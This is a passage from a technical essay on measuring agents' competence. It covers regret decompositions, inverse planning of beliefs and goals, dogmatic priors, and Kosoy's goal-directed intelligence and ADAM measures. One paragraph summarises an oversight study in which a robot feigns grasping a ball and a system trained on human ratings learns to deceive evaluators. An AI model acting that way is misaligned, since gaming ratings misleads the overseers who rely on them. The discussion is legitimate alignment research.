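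A person judged by infra-Bayesian regret would have to exploit the regularities in their surroundings, but would not have to predict everything else. The strictness of the standard depends on which regularities count. In the acquired-taste example, if the only available hypothesis is that A yields 0.5 a day and B yields somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the most anyone can guarantee over ten days is 5.0, and the explorer's regret is only 0.3. Adding the hypothesis that B yields 0.8 from the second day onwards raises the guarantee to 7.4 and the regret to 2.7. Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis in the class must get roughly what the most demanding true hypothesis guarantees. An evaluator therefore still has to decide whether the person could have been expected to think of acquired tastes.

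## Separating ignorance, false belief and poor planning

Two people who choose A every morning have the same policy and therefore the same average regret of 1.5, but their reasons may differ. One may be unusually pessimistic and almost sure that B is bad. The other may think the odds are even but plan badly, never looking further ahead than today. An evaluator who knows each person's own prior can tell these faults apart, and can also subtract the part of the regret that nobody could have avoided.

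### The price of ignorance

Write $V(\pi,w)$ for the expected utility of a policy averaged over the prior $w$, and $\pi_w$ for the Bayes-optimal policy under $w$. Adding and subtracting $V(\pi_w,w)$ in the definition of Bayesian regret splits it in two:

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi,w) = \Big[\sum_{\mu} w(\mu)V^*(\mu) - V(\pi_w,w)\Big] + \Big[V(\pi_w,w) - V(\pi,w)\Big].$$

The left-hand bracket is the *regret due to ignorance*, the Bayesian regret that even the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_w$ has. It is the same whatever the person does. The right-hand bracket is the person's regret above that minimum, which can't be negative because no policy does better than $\pi_w$ on average.

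With a half-and-half reference prior, the explorer's policy is Bayes-optimal, so its regret of 0.15 is due to ignorance. Always choosing A has a regret of 1.5, of which 0.15 is due to ignorance and 1.35 is excess. Over a hundred days, ignorance still accounts for 0.15, but the excess grows to 14.85.

The regret that ignorance makes unavoidable depends on what a person can do as well as on what they don't know. Suppose that choosing B commits them to it for the rest of the ten days. At even odds, nobody can then average more than 5.0, whereas the best choices in each known world would average 6.5. The unavoidable regret therefore rises to 1.5, and the excess regret falls to zero. The person who always chooses A has the same behaviour and regret as before, but there is now nothing to criticise in their choices.

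### When the person's own prior is different

Call the person's own prior $v$, and let $\pi_v$ be the policy that is Bayes-optimal under it. The excess then splits again:

$$V(\pi_w,w) - V(\pi,w) = \Big[V(\pi_w,w) - V(\pi_v,w)\Big] + \Big[V(\pi_v,w) - V(\pi,w)\Big].$$

The left-hand bracket is the cost of false belief, meaning what a person would lose, by the reference prior, if they planned perfectly on their own prior. The right-hand bracket shows how much their departures from that plan cost them, again by the reference prior. It can be negative, because a departure from a plan based on a bad belief may be an improvement. For this reason it can't serve as a measure of planning. The *planning loss* uses the person's own prior throughout:

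$$\mathrm{PL}(\pi,v) = V(\pi_v,v) - V(\pi,v).$$

Someone who gives "good" a 5 per cent chance does best, given that belief, by always choosing A. They would expect only 4.865 from trying B once and keeping the better option (5 per cent of 8.0 plus 95 per cent of 4.7), against 5.0 from always choosing A. So their planning loss is zero, and the whole excess of 1.35 comes from false belief.

This pessimist might try B by mistake on the first day and then act sensibly on what they find. The mistake raises their expected regret by 0.135 under their own prior but lowers it by 1.35 under the reference prior, exactly the amount their pessimism had added. Their average regret is then 0.15, the same as the explorer's.

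| | Own chance of "good" | Bayesian regret | Price of ignorance | Cost of false belief | Planning loss (own prior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts off trying B until day six | 50% | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Short-sighted, always A | 50% | 1.50 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Pessimist, always A | 5% | 1.50 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Pessimist who slips | 5% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 0.135 |

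An evaluator who looked only at total regret would give the last person full marks, even though that person failed to act on their own belief. Similarly, someone who thinks a medicine is useless and takes it by mistake for another pill may get better, but has not planned well. The evaluator must therefore measure planning loss under the person's own prior. As a result, the last three columns don't in general add up to the regret, though they do when the person's prior is the same as the reference prior.

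A false belief also adds no regret unless it changes what the person does. Someone who gives "good" a 20 per cent chance is well above the threshold of 1/11 for trying B, so they behave exactly like the explorer. "False" here only means that the belief differs from the evaluator's reference prior. If that prior gave "good" a 1 per cent chance, the explorer's belief would add 0.267 to their regret, and the person who always chooses A would have no excess regret.

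### Ignorance or chance

The loss from ignorance, for which nobody is responsible, also depends on where the evaluator draws the line between ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) and chance (aleatoric uncertainty). It disappears if the evaluator treats whether B is good as the result of a hidden coin flip within a single environment. The losses from false belief and poor planning stay the same, because each compares two policies under the same overall probabilities.

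The same thing happens when people care about results they never see. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* imagines Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to prevent malaria in Africa. Suppose she chooses each year between two charities. One saves a life with every gift and the other achieves nothing, but she can't find out which is which and considers the odds even. Someone who knew would save a life every year, so Alice's regret grows by half a life a year on average. If an evaluator instead replaces each unseen result with its expected value, half a life for either charity, Alice's expected utility stays the same but her regret falls to zero. As the essay explains, the informed agent in this comparison knows everything observable about the world but has to act as if it didn't know what the gifts achieve.

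An evaluator who wants an absolute score needs a principle for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) find the existing discussions incoherent and suggest that two categories are too few to cover all the quantities researchers have in mind. Researchers even disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty there is in a belief split between two opposite possibilities, like the one about B. According to ICLR's *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, some measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the candidate models disagree, while an axiomatic school reserves the maximum for a belief spread uniformly over all the models.

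*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* instead defines uncertainty in terms of a decision, as the loss a person expects from acting Bayes-optimally on their current beliefs. The reducible part is the loss they expect new data to remove. In the A/B example, a person with even odds can expect to gain 0.15 a day from a trial of B. That part of the loss is reducible, even if a hidden coin toss decided B's quality before the first morning. If someone tossed the coin again each day after the person chose, trying B would teach them nothing and none of the loss would be reducible.

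Asking whether a person could have reduced their uncertainty seems a better guide to judging them than asking whether something is "really" a matter of chance. Under this test, the hidden coin counts as ordinary ignorance, because the person can find out how it fell, while Alice's uncertainty about the charities does not, because she can't resolve it. But the evaluator still has to specify which data the person could have obtained. If a published audit of the charities exists, Alice can reduce her uncertainty.

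Work on automated prediction uses regret similarly. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) describes a predictor that minimises expected regret and declines to answer when it has seen too little data, rather than only when outcomes are noisy. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) treat regret as the reducible error and judge measures of epistemic uncertainty by how well they identify it. The paper proves that the best rule for choosing which cases to answer, when the aim is to limit both total error and regret, compares a weighted average of the two kinds of uncertainty with a threshold. A doctor shows the corresponding skill by referring a patient when a specialist would know more, but not when nobody could predict the outcome.

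### Regret by the person's own lights

Kosoy has proposed a "subjective" form of regret for AI systems that act on a user's behalf. It replaces the informed agent in the comparison with one that has only the user's knowledge but plans perfectly. The AI system should eventually do as well as this agent, by the user's values.

For a person acting for themselves, the subjective regret in the environment $\mu$ is $V(\pi_v,\mu) - V(\pi,\mu)$. For the pessimist who slips, this is 0.3 in the bad environment and −3.0 in the good one, where the mistake improves the outcome. The average of a person's subjective regret over their own prior is their planning loss. The pessimist gives the two environments weights of 95 and 5 per cent, so their planning loss is 0.135.

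This standard excuses ignorance and false belief, however silly the belief. That becomes a problem when the false belief is about whether to inquire. Suppose a landlord is certain, on no evidence, that his boiler is safe. By his own beliefs an inspection would waste money, so he has no planning loss if he never orders one. Another landlord thinks there is a one per cent chance of a dangerous leak and means to call an engineer, but he keeps putting it off, so he does have a planning loss. Most of us would blame the first landlord at least as much as the second.

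Using an earlier prior partly fixes this. Suppose the first landlord also began with a one per cent estimate, then talked himself out of it because inspections are expensive. Bayes' rule would not have changed his estimate without evidence. A Bayes-optimal agent with his original prior would have ordered the inspection, so by that prior the omission counts as a planning loss. Similarly, a person who starts with even odds on B and drifts to 5 per cent for no reason has a planning loss of zero by the later prior and 1.35 by the earlier one.

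Going back to a landlord's earlier beliefs doesn't help if he was always certain. Like Kosoy's paranoid agent, he can't be faulted if we judge him by his own prior. We can measure the regret his certainty causes only by using the reference prior, and we then count that regret as false belief.

Real people may not have a stable prior. Kosoy considered users who change their minds in ways that Bayes' rule can't explain, and suggested treating the user at each moment as a separate player in a game, with that moment's beliefs and goals. Regret is then the sum of what each player loses by not making their best move, given how the others will play. This agrees with ordinary subjective regret for someone who updates by Bayes' rule, but is more lenient toward someone who doesn't, because it penalizes each player only for acting badly on their current beliefs, not for how those beliefs changed.

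The subjective standard is very strict in one respect, however, because it compares the person with an agent that has the same knowledge but an unlimited ability to work out what follows from it. A chess beginner knows the rules, which are enough in principle to determine perfect play. Every blunder against a strong opponent therefore counts as a planning loss, even if no human could have avoided it. Kosoy wanted such a benchmark for AI systems because a system limited to what its user could work out would be held back by the user. She therefore suggested letting the user's knowledge refer to computations that the user can't carry out. To excuse people's limited brainpower, an evaluator would need a weaker benchmark, such as the best policy that someone could find in the time available.

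### Telling false beliefs from bad plans

So far the evaluator has known the person's prior, but in practice the evaluator would have to infer it from behaviour, and ten mornings of choosing A are consistent with both the pessimist and the short-sighted person. A longer horizon would separate them. With thirty days to go, the pessimist should try B, because 5 per cent is above the threshold of 1/31, whereas the short-sighted person, who looks only one day ahead, would still choose A. If a person starts trying B only when the horizon reaches about twenty days, the evaluator can infer that they give "good" a chance of roughly 5 per cent. But this inference assumes that the person plans correctly. Someone who gives "good" an even chance but strongly dislikes effort might also wait for a long horizon.

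*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives a formal reason to observe people in difficult cases. It proves that, for yes-or-no decisions in which a person's preferences amount to a trade-off between two kinds of mistake, the trade-off is easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. This holds even for some suboptimal decision-makers. We learn little from how a doctor treats obvious cases, because nearly every doctor would do the same. Borderline cases show how much evidence of illness this doctor needs before treating. But a doctor who treats at the slightest suspicion may dread missing an illness or may overestimate how common it is, and we can't tell which from that threshold alone.

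For well over a decade, researchers have been building models that represent beliefs separately from goals. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* traces one line of this work to cognitive science, where the "Bayesian theory of mind" models people as planners who act on beliefs that may be false.

#### A walk to lunch

An early attempt to infer beliefs, goals and planning faults together was that of Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their imaginary agent walks through a grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. It chooses each action $a$ with a probability proportional to

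$$e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}(a)},$$

where $\mathrm{EU}(a)$ is the expected utility of the action by the agent's own beliefs. If $\alpha$ is zero the agent moves at random, and as $\alpha$ grows it picks the best action more and more reliably.

The agent may also be impatient in a way that makes it abandon its own plans. The model multiplies a reward $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$, so a doughnut shop becomes more tempting as the agent gets close. A "naive" agent does not foresee the temptation, so it sets out for the vegetarian café, passes the doughnut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" agent expects to be tempted and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The researchers' program started with uniform priors over the agent's beliefs, utilities, impatience and noise, and used Bayes' rule to find the combinations that best explained a given walk.

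Suppose the agent takes the long route to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed. The agent may be avoiding doughnuts, or moving somewhat randomly. It may also have wanted noodles and believed the shop was open, in which case it planned well. The program assigns a probability to each of these three explanations.

Evans and colleagues then compared the program's explanations with people's. Thirty-one people explained the walk that ended at the doughnut shop, and 40 explained the long route. For each walk, people's three most common types of explanation matched the program's top three. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above impatience for both the people and the program. In another experiment, 120 people knew that the agent's beliefs were accurate and had seen it go to the café before. They gave their highest ratings to explanations involving temptation. This suggests that people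 blame poor planning once they can rule out false belief, although the earlier visits to the café may also have influenced them.

In the last experiment, 50 people saw the agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program calculated a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the people agreed that it did. The second figure has a reported margin of seven points, so it is consistent with an even split and is weak evidence that people reason as the program does. More importantly, the agents were fictional, so the experiments could show that the program explains behaviour roughly as people do, but not that either explanation is right.

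The program relies on a short list of possible faults to tell a false belief from a planning error. If a real person made a detour because they forgot where the café was, a program whose list didn't include forgetting would have to attribute the detour to their tastes, their impatience, noise or a false belief about the shops.

#### Landing a spacecraft

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studied people whose goal was known. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The method assumes that each player's actions would be close to optimal if the game's physics worked as the player believes. It then searches for the beliefs about physics that make the player's observed actions most likely.

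The goal has to vary as well. If the flags never moved, the method could explain any play by assuming that the player expected every action to carry the craft straight to the flags. Reddy and colleagues therefore used nine landing sites. As another safeguard against absurd results, they tested a version that assumes the player expects only outcomes that some action could produce under the real physics.

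The physics that best fitted the players' actions ran more slowly than the real game. Players seemed to underestimate gravity, and they often crashed. To help them, a program used the fitted model to work out where the player expected each action to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there. With this assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

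It is less clear that the players had false beliefs. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler model because they lack the mental resources to use the real one. Someone who can't press the keys quickly enough may also play as though the game were slower. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would help a player with slow reactions as much as one who misjudged gravity. One could test for false beliefs by asking players to predict where the craft will drift when they have no controls to operate.

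Simulations avoid this difficulty because the researchers choose the simulated user's beliefs. In simulations, the method recovered the false beliefs accurately. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user knew the true physics, inferred the wrong goals. A program that estimated goals and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than one that first learned the beliefs from tasks with known goals. In such methods, knowing what the person wants makes it possible to estimate what they believe.

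#### Recent methods

Later methods still have to hold one part of the problem fixed to infer another. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that the usual approach treats people as optimal, apart from noise, with respect to how the task really works. That approach therefore cannot account for false beliefs. Attention, the paper's subject, is hard to classify as either a matter of belief or a matter of planning. A driver who hits a kerb because they never looked at it had a false belief about the road, but if they knew that looking was worthwhile, they also made a planning error a moment earlier.

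*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers an agent's goal together with its beliefs at every step, so the beliefs can change as the agent observes more. Its model assumes that the agent usually takes the first step of the best plan from where it believes itself to be. A single number, $\beta$, sets how closely the agent keeps to this rule, so the model can describe bad planning only as random error. It could account for someone who always puts off unpleasant tasks only by giving them a strange goal or belief.

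Another approach is to ask people to judge results rather than produce them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) is about people who rate an AI system's behaviour to train it. In one example, an evaluator gives a good rating to a robot that has only put its hand in front of a ball. The rating is reasonable if the evaluator thinks the robot has grasped the ball, but a system that treats the rating as accurate learns to deceive.

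The paper represents what the evaluator believes happened as a list of features, each with a strength. This belief model and the ratings together determine how much the evaluator values different courses of events, up to an ambiguity that the paper characterises exactly. An evaluator who only rates an outcome doesn't have to plan, which avoids most of the trouble with planning errors. But the method has to assume that the ratings faithfully reflect what the evaluator values in the events they believe took place, because a careless or dishonest rating would look like a different belief or preference.

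The belief model only needs to "cover" the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. This is more realistic than requiring precise knowledge of what someone believes, but the work is so far theoretical, and a richer belief model may leave more ambiguity about what the evaluator values.

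## Formulas that score agency across possible environments

The methods described so far for inferring beliefs and goals start from a short list of things a person might want, believe or get wrong. Some theorists have tried to do without this list, using formulas that score a whole policy by how well it pursues goals, or by how much sense it makes to say that it pursues goals at all. Most of these theorists were thinking of machines, but the formulas can also be applied to people, since a person's behaviour is a policy too.

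### Average reward over computable environments

The best-known formula is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007). According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they surveyed some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and computer scientists before settling on their own. In their view, intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

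$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi,\mu).$$

The sum covers every environment with bounded total reward that a computer program can describe. $V(\pi,\mu)$ is the expected total reward, and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's description complexity in bits, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The weights have to be unequal because, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out, there are infinitely many such environments, so a uniform average over them is impossible.

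Apart from a constant factor, this is expected utility under one particular reference prior. Ranking policies by $\Upsilon$ therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Bayesian regret under that prior, provided that utility means the environment's reward. That is a serious restriction when measuring people, because if the reward is money, a monk scores badly however well he lives as a monk. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program computes $K$ for every input, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes the definition as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

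A less obvious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Theorists express this as a choice of *universal machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching machines changes every $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two. This does little harm in pure prediction, where it adds only a fixed number of errors to the bound on a learner's mistakes, but a few bits can matter a great deal when choosing actions.

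Suppose the only two environments are the good and bad ones from the ten-day choice between A and B. If the good one takes three more bits to describe, it gets an eighth of the bad one's weight. Its probability is then 1/9, which is above the threshold of 1/11, so the explorer scores better than the stayer. With four extra bits, the probability falls to 1/17 and the stayer scores better. Over a hundred days, the explorer would still score better with six extra bits, but not with seven. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial".

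### The dogmatic prior

How bad the choice can get is the subject of Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They start with any computable policy $\pi$, such as doing nothing, and an ordinary prior $\xi$ over all computable environments. They then construct a "hell" environment $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, this environment produces observations and rewards exactly as $\xi$ predicts. After the first departure from $\pi$, it gives zero reward forever. The *dogmatic prior* mixes the two in the proportions

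$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\,\nu \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

An agent with this prior that disobeys $\pi$ gets nothing if $\nu$ is true and at most 1 otherwise, so it expects at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from obeying, obedience is the only optimal choice. Obeying never weakens the agent's belief in the hell environment, because an obedient agent sees just what it would have seen without that environment. This generalizes Kosoy's example of a paranoid agent that never lifts its left arm.

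Leike and Hutter draw several consequences for Legg and Hutter's measure. AIXI gets the top score on its own machine by definition, but it can score close to the minimum if it uses a dogmatic prior. An evaluator can also change the measure instead of the agent, so that doing nothing scores very close to the maximum. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some prior. Another prior makes all policies equally good, because it in effect scrambles the agent's actions with a random string before they reach the world.

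In one example, the task is to predict a sequence of binary digits, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing at random. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* later adapted the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture, by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes deviating from the policy.

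The choice between A and B shows the effect. Suppose the prior gives weight $h$ to the hypothesis that touching B reduces all later payments to zero, and otherwise keeps the odds even between good and bad. The stayer gets 5.0 whatever happens, while the explorer expects $6.35(1-h)$, so the stayer's policy is optimal once $h$ exceeds about 21 per cent. A longer horizon barely changes this, since the threshold never rises above 23 per cent. Without the hell hypothesis, a long horizon made never exploring unreasonable for all but the most extreme priors.

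Nobody has managed to define a "natural" machine that might exclude such priors. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that a candidate machine and a reference machine each have a short translator for the other, but this limits the bias only relative to the reference machine, which someone still has to choose. Comparing policies without weights doesn't work either. Leike and Hutter prove that, over all computable environments, no policy is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere, because some environment always rewards the other policy and punishes its rival.

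Even given their results, some priors are more reasonable than others. It is strange to believe that a new brand of coffee has a 21 per cent chance of leading to eternal misery. Most evaluators would easily reject that belief, but for reasons that aren't part of the formula.

### Every policy is optimal for something

Every person's policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior and some utility function, so if no single prior will do, an evaluator cannot measure competence by asking whether such a pair exists. One can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly what the person does. A contrived prior works just as well. For example, a man with ordinary preferences who walks into the same lamp post every morning is acting optimally if he believes that walking round it leads to hell.

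The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. A utility function that lists everything the man does is ad hoc and takes longer to write down than one that rewards him for getting to work unhurt.

### Why simple explanations are not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this remedy fails when the person may be irrational in unknown ways. They describe a person by a pair $(p,R)$. The reward function $R$ is what the person wants. The *planner* $p$ turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. Their observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy $\pi$, which is more than any real observer knows. The observer then looks for a pair with $p(R) = \pi$.

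Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because one possible planner ignores its input and always produces $\pi$. Three of these pairs are especially easy to construct.

| Planner | Reward function | Interpretation of someone who always picks A | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces $\pi$ whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and acts by reflex | 0 |
| Takes the action with the most immediate reward | 1 for doing as $\pi$ does, 0 otherwise | Wants to pick A for its own sake | 0 |
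| Takes the action with the least immediate reward | −1 for doing as $\pi$ does, 0 otherwise | Hates picking A and always does it | 1 a day |

So the same behaviour can get a perfect mark or the worst possible one. Simplicity cannot rule out any of the three pairs. A short program can recover $\pi$ from any pair that fits, by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. Short programs can also build each of the three pairs from $\pi$, so all three are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

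The correct pair of planner and reward function also has a close rival, in which the reward function's sign is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. This pair produces the same behaviour and is only slightly more complex, so simplicity cannot distinguish a competent person from a perfectly perverse one who wants the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these claims for any "reasonable" language, meaning one in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They also conjecture that the correct pair is substantially more complex than the three degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answers. Their case for this is informal. A correct description would have to state how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for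 wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and sometimes change their own minds about it. The conjecture is plausible, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because the reversed pair is enough to show that simplicity can't determine what someone wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to a helper who knows nothing about the person's planner. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

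They also tried several other measures of complexity. Penalising running time as well as length doesn't rule out the planner that ignores its input, because running it takes about as long as running $\pi$. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, still allows at least one degenerate pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex also fails, because a contrived pair can use one trick in half of all situations and another in the rest.

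Looking inside the person's head might help. In the paper's poker example, Alice calls with a full house. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same call. An observer who could read Alice's decision procedure would see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but only if the observer knew what its parts stood for.

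People judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions that observation alone can't supply, which they call *normative assumptions*. An example would be that people seldom do the exact opposite of what they want.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Armstrong and Mindermann look for the shortest explanation that reproduces a policy exactly. In reply, Kosoy looks instead for a simple goal that the policy serves better than any simple policy could.

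Write $V_U(\pi,\zeta)$ for the expected value of a utility function $U$ when a person follows $\pi$ and environments have the prior $\zeta$. A policy $\pi$ has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least $g$ if there are a prior $\zeta$ and a utility function $U$ such that every policy $\pi'$ with $V_U(\pi',\zeta) \ge V_U(\pi,\zeta)$ satisfies

$$C(\pi') \;\ge\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta) + C(U) + g.$$

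$C(\pi')$ is the complexity of a policy that does at least as well as the person, and $C(U)$ is the complexity of the goal. The prior $\zeta_0$ is a simplicity prior, which gives less weight to more complex hypotheses. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)$, measures in bits how far $\zeta$ departs from $\zeta_0$. It is infinite if $\zeta$ rules out something that $\zeta_0$ allows, so a person can't get credit by being absolutely certain. $g$ is the complexity left after subtracting $C(U)$ and this divergence from $C(\pi')$.

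Suppose a harbour pilot's goal of bringing ships in safely and her prior about tides and currents together take 2,000 bits to describe, and every policy that does as well as hers takes at least 5,000. Her goal-directed intelligence is then at least 3,000 bits. Her actual policy, with all its personal quirks, might take 6,000 bits to describe, but the quirks don't raise her score because a policy without them would do just as well.

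A contrived utility function that rewards steering exactly as she steers has to contain her policy, so it takes about 6,000 bits to describe. The only policy that does as well is her own, which also takes about 6,000 bits, so the difference is zero. The perverse interpretation, in which she wants to wreck ships and is bad at it, scores even lower. The policy "full speed ahead" wrecks far more ships than she does and takes perhaps 50 bits to describe, so subtracting the bits needed to describe the goal leaves a large negative number.

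Kosoy's formula addresses the problem of the reversed pair because it has no separate planner in which to store systematic errors, and it favours goals that the person serves well. A drawback is that if someone really is bad at getting what they want, the formula may assign them a different goal. Armstrong and Mindermann could fairly call this a normative assumption, but it is a fairly mild one and close to how we usually judge strangers.

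A commenter on Kosoy's proposal doubted that anything could score much above zero, because a small wrapper can turn any policy into a reward function that the policy maximises. Any trick that shortens this reward function also shortens the policy, so the policy can never be much more complex than the reward function. Kosoy answered that this is true of the contrived reward function, which is why it scores about zero. Other reward functions can be far simpler than a policy that does well on them, and $g$ depends on the best one. A policy without such a reward function gets a low score, as it should.

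#### Contrived priors

Kosoy also claimed that nobody can cheat by hiding the policy in the prior, but the formula as she first wrote it seems to have a gap. Suppose someone makes 1,000 choices between A and B by tossing a coin. No short program reproduces the sequence, so describing it takes about 1,000 bits. Now suppose the prior puts a weight of 7/8 on a hell environment that punishes any departure from the sequence, and 1/8 on the simplicity prior. The divergence measures only how far the simplicity prior's weight has shrunk, which is $\log_2 8$, or three bits, and doesn't include the length of the new hypothesis.

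If the expected rewards from continuing never fall below an eighth of the maximum, only this exact sequence is optimal under that prior. The coin-tosser's $g$ is then nearly 1,000 bits for a very simple goal. Kosoy expected to prove that randomly generated policies rarely have high scores, but that can't be true if this construction works. Her 2023 version rules out the construction by penalizing the prior differently.

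#### Counting computation

Ordinary description complexity raises a further problem, because $g$ stays near zero if the prior is computable. The optimal policy can then be described as "the optimal policy for this goal and this prior", which is hardly longer than the descriptions of the goal and the prior together.

Kosoy first dealt with this by including computation in $C$. Her measure is a weighted sum of the length of the program that constructs the policy, the time and memory that program needs, and the time and memory needed to run the policy. It uses the logarithms of the times, so that trying every string of $n$ bits adds about as much to $C$ as storing one. A policy can then have a high $C$ even if its goal is easy to state, because finding a good plan is often much harder than recognising one.

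Kosoy later noticed that a version without computation also works if $\zeta_0$ is the Solomonoff prior, an uncomputable simplicity prior over all computable hypotheses. The short description of the optimal policy is then not a program. If no computable policy does as well as $\pi$, $g$ is infinite and she calls $\pi$ "perfectly goal-directed".

In either version, changing the universal machine changes $g$ by no more than a constant. Legg and Hutter's measure has no such guarantee, as the dogmatic prior shows.

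### ADAM

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contains a revised formula, the *Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure* or ADAM:

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\Big[\min_{\pi':\,V_U(\pi',\zeta_M)\,\ge\,V_U(\pi,\zeta_M)} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U,M)\Big].$$

$M$ is a universal machine and $\zeta_M$ is the Solomonoff prior it defines. The minimum is the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as $\pi$. The formula then subtracts $K(U,M)$, the length of the shortest joint description of the goal and the machine on a fixed reference machine. The supremum is the highest score any interpretation gives, or the limit that scores approach if no interpretation attains it.

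Replacing the divergence with $K(U,M)$ deals with the coin-tosser. Leike and Hutter's construction needs a machine with a particular sequence built in to make every departure from that sequence lead to hell. Describing the machine then also takes about 1,000 bits, so the advantage disappears.

Kosoy lists four properties that she describes as easy to check:

- AIXI's score is infinite, since no computable policy does as well.
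- The score of a computable policy is at most about $K(\pi)$. The policy does as well as itself, so the minimum can't exceed its own length.
- Computable policies can have arbitrarily high scores, close to their own complexity.
- Changing the reference machine changes the score only by a constant.

Because of the second property, she describes the score as roughly the number of bits in a policy that contribute to its agency. The property also limits how high simple devices can score. A machine with $n$ internal states takes on the order of $n\log n$ bits to describe, so its score can't be higher than that. It isn't known whether any machines come close to this limit, or whether random generation can produce high scores, though she conjectures that random generation can't.

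A commenter raised a problem that matters a great deal for measuring people. A program that searches through possible policies and picks a good one can be very short, even if it would run for longer than the age of the universe. Such a program may do as well as almost any agent, which keeps the agent's score low. Because ADAM ignores running time, even an outstanding harbour pilot could score close to zero. Kosoy agreed that the point was important, but she regards this version as a toy model and expects a realistic one to count computation, as her earlier measure did.

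#### Inferring the goal when the prior is fixed

For finding out what an agent wants, Kosoy starts with an easier case in which the evaluator already knows the prior $\zeta$:

$$g_0(\pi) = \sup_{U}\Big[\min_{\pi':\,V_U(\pi',\zeta)\,\ge\,V_U(\pi,\zeta)} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U)\Big].$$

The candidates for the person's utility function are the functions that reach the supremum or come close to it, which usually excludes the contrived function that rewards $\pi$ for being $\pi$. This variant resembles a regret score with a fixed reference prior, and it too depends on which prior the evaluator fixes. The choice of machine for measuring $K$ is the only one that still makes almost no difference.

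Kosoy hoped that a perfect agent's goal would be almost unique. She conjectured that if one policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, the functions must be *locally equivalent*. This means that among histories close enough to any given history, each function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. She has since marked the conjecture as false in that form. A commenter asked about a Go program that values some bizarre position at −1.01 instead of −1. If good play never leads there, the change doesn't affect the program's moves. Kosoy gave a general counterexample, in which the second utility function is zero after some action that the policy never takes.

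Likewise, the stayer, who never touches B, reveals very little about how much they would value different experiences after choosing it. Kosoy thinks a modified conjecture may hold, but even that would cover only ideal agents. A person's score is finite, so several quite different goals might fit almost equally well.

### Bits and utility

Goal-directed intelligence and ADAM measure policy complexity in bits, whereas regret measures lost utility. Rescaling a person's utilities changes their regret but leaves the number of bits essentially the same, so an evaluator can use bits to compare people with different goals. But a person can't convert bits into anything they care about, so a score of 3,000 bits doesn't show whether the pilot loses one ship a year or one in a lifetime.

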